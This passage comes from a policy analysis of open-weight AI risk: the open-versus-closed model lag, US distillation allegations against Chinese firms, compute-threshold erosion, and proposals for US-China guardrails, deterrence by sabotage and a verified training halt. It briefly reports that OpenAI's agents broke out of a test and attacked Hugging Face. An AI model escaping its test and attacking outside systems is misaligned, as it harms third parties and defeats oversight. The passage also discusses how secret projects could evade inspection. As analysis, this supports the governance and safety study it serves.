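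| Epoch AI | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some commentators expect the lag to vanish. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of the company AiEnsured, said that "soon there won't be a gap at all", according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The autumn figures don't support his prediction, although Epoch AI's and AISI's results can't be compared month for month because they use different tests.

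The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train hard for the public ones, and that closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that the outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look too big on private tests. AISI's results may slightly overstate the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

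AISI also cautioned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3 was the first chance to find out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a second test, based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

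Three months after Mythos Preview completed the whole network attack in three of ten attempts, K3 completed it in one of ten. A three-month delay helps only defenders who act quickly, and by November open-source maintainers had patched just 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### What the US agencies allege

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called this extraction the core of the companies' AI development and said it happened "likely with Chinese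 government awareness".

The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies also say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

The next day, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as baseless. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American developers distil Chinese models too. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious'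 AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP.

The ministry is right that the practice is common. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But how common it is does not address the charge that the Chinese companies evaded restrictions on who could use the American models.

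Outsiders can confirm only part of the story. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 calls itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 therefore probably learned from text that Claude wrote, but his finding does not show which Claude model wrote it, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately or picked it up from the web. In February Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fake accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, but only Anthropic has the records.

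The claim about Fable is harder to support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, first made it in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. Fable was available to the public from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of access before it announced K3 on 16 July.

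Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* reports that Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute does not think distillation alone could produce a model as strong as K3 so soon after Fable. The article leaves out Fable's first few days online, but counting them hardly changes the argument. Hancock is probably right that Fable explains little of K3's ability. The agencies may still be right that Moonshot used Fable's answers, because a developer can add new examples late in training.

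The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic did not release the model until 29 September 2025. The mistake does not refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to take every detail on trust.

How much distillation helps is also in dispute. The agencies say it greatly shortens development. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute told Punto Informatico that it matters less and less, because it passes on a model's style more than its most advanced abilities. Those abilities require reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. He thinks doing this through another company's paid service would be too slow and expensive.

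K3's uneven results suggest another limit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3 is strong at general programming but weak at hacking. That would fit with K3 having learned from Claude's public answers, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking. But if The Decoder is right, the safeguards that stop criminals from using a hosted model also make its most dangerous abilities harder to distil.

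### Why fixed thresholds go out of date

Dangerous capabilities can spread even without copying, because the cost of training a model to a given level falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to cheaper chips and better algorithms. These improvements let more developers reach a level that only the richest could afford before, but they also let the richest go further. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later at lower cost.

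This causes trouble for any rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute. Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train today, and that algorithms improve threefold a year, Barnett's lowest figure:

Operations needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years, a developer could produce the same capability with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it.

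Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released six months later. K2.5 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, 148.2 against 147.4, with 86 times less compute. The comparison probably exaggerates algorithmic progress, since the figure for Grok is speculative and Moonshot may have saved compute by distilling other models. But a regulator who looked only at compute would have treated K2.5 as a minor model. Its training compute is even below 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

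Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to supervise more and more harmless developers. If a rule instead covered only the ten best models in the world, a model would escape it as soon as ten others overtook it, even though it was as dangerous as before. Testing each model for particular abilities is more accurate, but somebody has to do it before the developer publishes the weights.

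Running a model is also getting cheaper. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### What a small group gains

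The two government institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. A criminal gang could use such a model to attempt more break-ins than its members could on their own, and no company could stop the gang by closing its account.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a more practical danger. GLM-5.3 had turned Mozilla's security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes the code of its fixes before it sends the updates to users, so an attacker can use the fix to locate the flaw instead of having to discover it.

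The largest open models still require many chips to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, it would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. A small group would probably have to rent them, and the rental company could ask questions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University proposes requiring data centres to identify customers who train large models and report what they are doing. The Biden administration suggested a similar rule in 2024, but Punto Informatico reports that the Trump administration has not taken it further. To catch a small group, such a rule would have to cover customers who only run models. It would not affect smaller models that fit on the group's own computers.

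Biological weapons are the greater fear, but the best experiment so far found no clear benefit to novices from using AI. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants attempted tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. Only about nine people completed them in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

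The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances of success.

The experiment ran from June to August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar one with a 2026 model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores higher on Epoch AI's general index than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models available when the trial began. General scores are a poor guide to laboratory biology, but an armed group can now download a model that is probably at least as capable overall as those the novices used. Because the trial tested novices, it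 also can't show how much a trained biologist would gain. The result gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned beginners into weapon-makers, but it doesn't justify publishing a much stronger model without testing it.

### Whether to restrict the most dangerous releases

The argument for restriction is that a company can later release a model it wrongly withheld, but cannot take back one it wrongly published. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

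Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies that defenders need open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked his company in July 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. This is a real benefit, but it is better evidence that open models help companies with skilled engineers than that they help hospitals. It also does not show that defenders need the strongest models to be public, because developers can give selected defenders access without publishing the weights.

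AISI says that some safety research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights. Businesses can also run an open model on their own machines, so their data stays private and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. But these benefits do not depend on publishing the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

Independence is the hardest benefit of open weights to replace. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, and in June 2026 Anthropic's customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 because of a letter from Washington. A government or company elsewhere that relies on downloaded weights can't lose them that way. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the same worry in India, where businesses that use Chinese models might lose access to new ones. They would keep the versions they already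 have.

Washington has mostly worried that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American demand on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compares the spread of Chinese models to that of cheap network equipment from Huawei, which the United States later paid billions of dollars to remove. Uren calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" but praises its call for American alternatives.

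The US government has not restricted open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distillation, but it had not done so by November. That month, Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described a proposal to make American companies reveal which Chinese models they use. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open models, which nobody can correct after release.

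In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes protecting American developers from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the developers would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The tests are a sensible condition, and American models could win customers from Chinese ones. But this arrangement would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a more dangerous model.

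China publicly champions open models, yet in October its government proposed export controls on some of the most advanced ones. The criteria reportedly include training compute of 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, and the commerce ministry says the controls are limited. Moonshot's K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, so the company might need a licence to publish a similar model in future. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, and the rule might cover it only because of its ranking. The draft was open for comment until 15 November.

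Beijing may want to keep valuable technology at home rather than prevent misuse, and officials could approve every application. Chinese companies have shown some caution of their own. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work. The company still published a model that can turn Firefox's fixes into attacks.

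The case for restricting release is persuasive for the few models that independent testers find could seriously help with attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons. For most other models, the benefits of openness seem to outweigh the risks. Only a handful of companies can train models that dangerous, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so a rule on publication would not need many governments to agree, but it would need both the United States and China. If even one company released such a model, armed groups could download it.

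## Agreements to limit frontier AI development when some states stay outside

In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI models, with modest aims so far. Researchers have proposed two more ambitious schemes. In one, the major powers threaten to sabotage any AI project that could let its owner dominate the rest. In the other, they agree to stop training more capable models until somebody knows how to do it safely. None of these approaches requires every state to sign, but they differ in how they treat states that stay outside.

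| Design | What the major powers would do | Other states | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China understanding | Warn each other of accidents and keep the strongest models from third parties | Have no duties and no say | Could not get the strongest models |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Threaten to disable a rival's most dangerous projects | Face the same threat, or a refusal to sell them chips | Could not get chips, weights or a hosted model's help |
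| General halt | Stop large training runs and accept inspection | May join, but get no chips if they refuse and could face force | Face criminal law and a shortage of chips |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China's foreign ministry announced only that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024.

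Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Both men also run the trade negotiations, so the AI talks get senior attention, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could easily interrupt them.

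Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week, and the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Both describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither quoted passage mentions non-state actors, though Bessent had said in May that the dialogue's purpose concerned them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

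The United States and China promised another exchange by November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would adopt "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). United Daily News reported that the promised exchange was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

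Bessent also described an understanding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The word "major" is also vague, and probably does not cover a drone that finishes an attack on one tank by itself. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on such weapons.

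### Why rivals might keep others out together

Most arms control agreements require each rival to give up something that would help it against the other. A rule against arming third parties requires much less, because neither the United States nor China gains when a criminal gang can shut down hospitals. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a similar interest in 1967, when they presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while backing opposite sides in Vietnam.

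Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that non-state actors could gain the ability to carry out cyberattacks or misuse biology, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have suspected Washington of ordering it, and a warning channel could have helped.

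The United States and China share an interest in keeping the strongest models from armed groups, but a rule against letting them have such models would change much more for Chinese companies. American companies already keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves, while Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants cooperation on cyberattacks and accidents, but she warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open models and scientific exchange. She also says China would not accept reviews on terms set by the United States alone. But Bessent told CNBC in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world".

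China's draft export controls on its most advanced models may offer a way around this problem. China could restrict a dangerous release under its own law, without appearing to obey the United States, and American companies could keep withholding the weights of comparable models. Neither government would have to sign anything, though each would have to trust the other not to change its mind.

### Whether either side could check

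David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that the United States could not verify whether China was complying with an AI agreement. How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. A secret training run would be hard to detect and could give the country that cheated a large advantage, but anyone with an internet connection can see whether a company has published a model's weights. If Moonshot released a model that the two governments had agreed to withhold, American officials would know within hours.

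It would be harder to tell whether a Chinese agency had secretly passed a model to an armed group. But a government that did so would be giving a valuable secret to people who might lose it or use it against that government, so it would have reasons to hold back even if nobody could check.

The objection is also weaker against an incident channel, since the United States gives up nothing if China fails to use it. The greater danger is a false sense of security, because a government might hide an embarrassing accident while its rival assumed from the silence that nothing had happened.

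Limits on training itself need an answer to Sacks's objection, either actual inspection methods or another way to make a rival hold back.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on threats instead of promises to avoid the problem of states staying outside an agreement. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task.

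Suppose one state is close to building superintelligent AI. If it keeps control of the system, it might gain a decisive military advantage. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so they have reason to interfere before the project succeeds. They could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the data centre's computers, and finally bomb the data centre. Because each state expects this, none openly tries to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

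They don't expect such threats to work on terrorists. Against terrorist groups and "small pariah states", their plan is to cut off supply:

- Governments would keep track of advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from selling them to such actors.
- Developers would protect the weights of their best models from theft.
- AI companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

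The plan's main attraction is that no state has to join it. A state cannot escape the threat by refusing to sign a treaty, and it gains nothing by signing one and cheating. The plan also distinguishes the major powers, which have a great deal to lose, from groups that threats are unlikely to stop.

### Problems with the threat

The threat of sabotage only works if states can see each other's AI projects and damage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that both are probably possible now, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making data centres more transparent. That would help, but states would have to consent to it, so the scheme would start to need the kind of agreement it was meant to replace.

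Another difficulty, identified by Barnett and Scher, is that security at an AI company would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let a rival government spy and commit sabotage. This is possible in principle, since the best state hackers are far more capable than most gangs. But no company can set its defences that precisely, and every improvement against thieves would also weaken the deterrent.

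The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states explain in advance how they would respond to each step, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions are sensible, but the paper's table of problems lists "define escalation thresholds" among those with no purely technical solution. Companies improve their models continuously, so it is hard to say which training run would justify an attack.

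History also gives mixed evidence about whether states would carry out such threats. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Threats of force therefore seem most credible against weaker states, but the plan relies on them mainly to restrain the strongest states.

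An attack might also achieve less than the planners hoped. After the strikes on Iran, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre would destroy expensive chips, but the engineers would still have their knowledge, and a copy of the weights might be stored elsewhere. The owner would then have a strong reason to rebuild in secret.

So deterrence by sabotage looks more useful as a last resort than as a plan for governments to rely on every day. The proposal's measures against terrorists are easier to defend, and governments could adopt them without accepting the rest.

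### A draft treaty to halt development

Barnett and Scher compared several possible futures. Under threats of sabotage, they rated the risk of war as high and the risk that humans lose control of AI as moderate. They rated both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt. These are their own judgements, and both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt. They admit that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI.

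In November 2025, Scher and other MIRI researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China.

| Subject | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Training | No training run may exceed 10²⁴ operations. Developers must report runs above 10²² in advance and accept monitoring |
| Further training of existing models | No run may exceed 10²³ operations |
| Chips | Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a registered, monitored facility |
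| Chip factories | Inspectors track new AI chips from production onwards |
| Research | States forbid work that would advance frontier AI or make the agreement harder to verify |
| Inspection | An international body checks how owners use registered chips, and can ask to inspect suspicious sites |
| Non-members | Members sell them no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and may use sanctions, sabotage or, in the extreme case, military force to stop a dangerous project |

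The draft's training limit is much stricter than the term "frontier AI" might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with nearly six times as many operations as the draft allows. The draft would ban building better models but not using AI, so companies could keep selling the models they already had. Armed groups could also keep using open models published before the halt.

The draft agreement limits research as well as chips because better methods would gradually defeat limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which takes the agreement as its starting point, explains that neither limit would be enough alone. The forbidden research might include ways to train a model across many scattered computers, because inspectors would then have no single large site to look for.

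### How many chips a secret project needs

A government might sign the agreement but secretly try to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Over a year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, each chip would contribute roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations.

Chips needed for a one-year run = total operations ÷ operations per chip per year

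The government would need about 40,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would use around 60 megawatts, as much power as 50,000 American homes. A rival's intelligence service would have a good chance of noticing a site that large, though the government could disguise it as an ordinary data centre or factory.

Buying 40,000 H100s after the agreement began would be difficult, because inspectors would be watching the factories. But the government might already have them, since they would be only 6 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A register of chips would start with large gaps, which officials would have to fill using sales records, searches and informers.

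Better algorithms would then reduce the number of chips the government needed. The next table starts from Barnett's lowest rate, threefold a year, and shows what would happen if the research limits had no effect, halved the rate, or cut it by 90%.

| Years after the halt | Progress at full speed | At half speed | At one-tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 chips | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 13,000 | 32,000 |
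| 4 | 490 | 4,400 | 26,000 |
| 6 | 54 | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 6 | 490 | 16,000 |

If research continued at full speed, the project would fit below the 16-chip limit after about seven years, and nobody would have to register the cluster. At half speed, this would take about 14 years, and at a tenth of the speed, about 70. These figures are rough because progress would not be so steady, but they show that a long halt depends at least as much on slowing research as on counting chips.

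How much a legal ban would slow frontier AI research is very uncertain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, since the remaining researchers could choose the most promising ideas. But they would have lost most of their colleagues and could no longer read new papers from the leading companies.

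Small experiments would be nearly impossible to stop. The same paper cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. But some of the most important improvements behave differently at large scale, so researchers often have to test them on many more chips. A secret project would then have to either trust methods it had not tested at scale or build a cluster that others might find.

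Further training of an existing model would be easier to hide. Sixteen H100s, which no one would have to register, could perform the prohibited 10²³ operations in about six months. Kimi K3 would not fit in their memory, but many smaller open models would. The draft would therefore be weaker against a group improving a published model than against a state training one from scratch.

### What would reveal it

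As the number of chips falls, inspectors would have to rely more on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 methods that could help governments check compliance. It puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding secret projects, and suggests paying them. An American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An offer of asylum for themselves and their families might matter more to whistleblowers in a country that punishes leaks.

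The size of a secret project's team affects how likely the project is to be exposed. Suppose each person has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of exposing it, deliberately or by mistake. A project with 300 people would have a 78 per cent chance of exposure within a year, compared with 14 per cent for a project with 30 people. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, whereas a frightened workforce might keep quiet together.

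A serious project today would probably need a substantial team of specialists. The paper roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing frontier AI. Intelligence agencies could look for experts who suddenly stop publishing, change jobs or move to a remote town. Inspectors could interview these experts, and police could run sting operations to catch anyone willing to rent chips to a banned project.

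AI systems may soon do much of this research, which would let a government manage with fewer people. Unlike human researchers, these systems would not refuse the work on moral grounds or seek asylum abroad. But they need chips to run on, and governments could monitor them more closely than they could legally monitor employees. The paper therefore also proposes limiting the development and spread of models that can do AI research.

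Companies that openly work on AI would be easier to supervise. Inspectors could work full-time in their offices, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's trade secrets if the system worked properly. An agreement could also require several employees from different departments to sign regular statements that no banned research was under way, so a manager who wanted to cheat would need their cooperation.

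Other proposals include software that monitors researchers' work computers and possibly lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for this purpose. Democracies would have trouble accepting all of these intrusive measures. Some methods would also fail where the government itself runs the secret project, because it could give inspectors a false address and arrest anyone who revealed the real one.

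Verification would therefore work well against large projects for the first few years, and against companies in countries that wanted the agreement to succeed. It would be much weaker against a small state laboratory later on. That partly answers Sacks. The United States could not be certain that China was complying, but China would run a serious risk of discovery if it tried to hide a training run as large as today's largest.

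### States that refuse to join

A country outside the halt would face different obstacles. If North Korea wanted the same 40,000 chips, it would need $1.2 billion at about $30,000 per chip, which is less than the FBI says it stole in one cryptocurrency theft in 2025. It would also have to find enough sellers and 60 megawatts of reliable electricity. A purchase this large would be very hard if the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips all belonged to the agreement.

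After four years of unrestricted progress, however, North Korea would need only about 490 chips, which would cost roughly $15 million and use less than a megawatt of power. Members could no longer rely on export controls to stop it, so they would have to slow research, find the site, or use the stronger measures in the draft.

The clause on military force raises many of the same fears as deterrence by sabotage. But before using force, members would have inspection results and an international body in which to discuss them, and could offer the outsider a way to comply. This should reduce the chance of an attack based on a mistake, but it would not remove the danger, especially if the outsider had nuclear weapons.

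The agreement could probably survive if North Korea stayed outside, because North Korea is far behind. It could not survive without both the United States and China, because each has companies near the frontier, and if either kept building better models, the other would see little reason to stop. A middle-sized country with few chips would matter less at first, but could become a problem if it let foreign developers use its territory or attracted researchers who had lost their jobs.

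Dodge and Hochberg's objection to treaties between rivals applies fully to a halt, since members might not discover a small violation in time. The draft reduces this problem by requiring both countries to accept inspection before they rely on each other's promises, but neither government has offered to accept it.

### Slowing down without a treaty

Some company leaders want to slow AI development without halting it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

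Outside evaluators could begin work without waiting for China. A slowdown is harder, because the companies that took part might lose their lead. 80,000 Hours estimated that American companies were six and a half months ahead. If they slowed to half their usual speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the Chinese companies would catch up in about 13 months. It might take longer, because Chinese companies seem to learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Chip controls could also slow them.

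American companies could probably accept a short delay to test a dangerous model, but they could not delay indefinitely on their own. A delay would help most if they used it for something specific, such as giving software companies time to repair flaws or improving security around the model's weights.

American politicians disagree about going further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also says it needs to be watched. He has promised joint guardrails with Xi, which suggests he might accept a narrow agreement, though probably not one that shut down American training runs.

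China's public statements favor cooperation more but are just as vague about limits. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that their countries should jointly prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Before the May summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Neither man proposed a limit on training or offered to admit foreign inspectors. Xiao Qian calls a sweeping agreement with the United States "unrealistic" and would rather begin with joint exercises and exchanges on how to test models.

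## Judging partial containment against a ban

Xiao Qian still sees a use for limited cooperation, but Dodge and Hochberg doubt that AI agreements are worth pursuing at all. They argue that rivals will cheat, that inspectors cannot count AI the way they count missiles, and that treaties bind only countries whose courts enforce them. They conclude that the United States should deny its rivals the technology without seeking their consent.

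### Denial instead of treaties

As evidence of cheating, they cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and later Soviet and Russian breaches of arms control agreements. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else while it carried on in secret. Seth Center, who led the American delegation in the 2024 AI talks, partly shares their suspicion. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he recalled that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". But he thinks a body of Chinese researchers now takes the risks more seriously.

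Versailles is a weaker example than it looks because, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond. Denying technology to a rival takes the same will, and the US government has changed its rules several times on which chips China may buy.

The argument about counting is that arms control caps things inspectors can see, while AI depends on computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg claim that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". (According to a footnote, Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) Some supporters of arms control accept part of the argument. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether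 it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model might do. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, suggests informal commitments for technologies that nobody can count. Governments can agree on such commitments faster but can also abandon them more easily.

Large training runs are easier to monitor than finished models. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any run above a certain size and let a joint body compare records of chip use with chip inventories. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that outsiders can audit limits on frontier development. Daley warns that each extra inspection may expose something a rival could exploit, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept.

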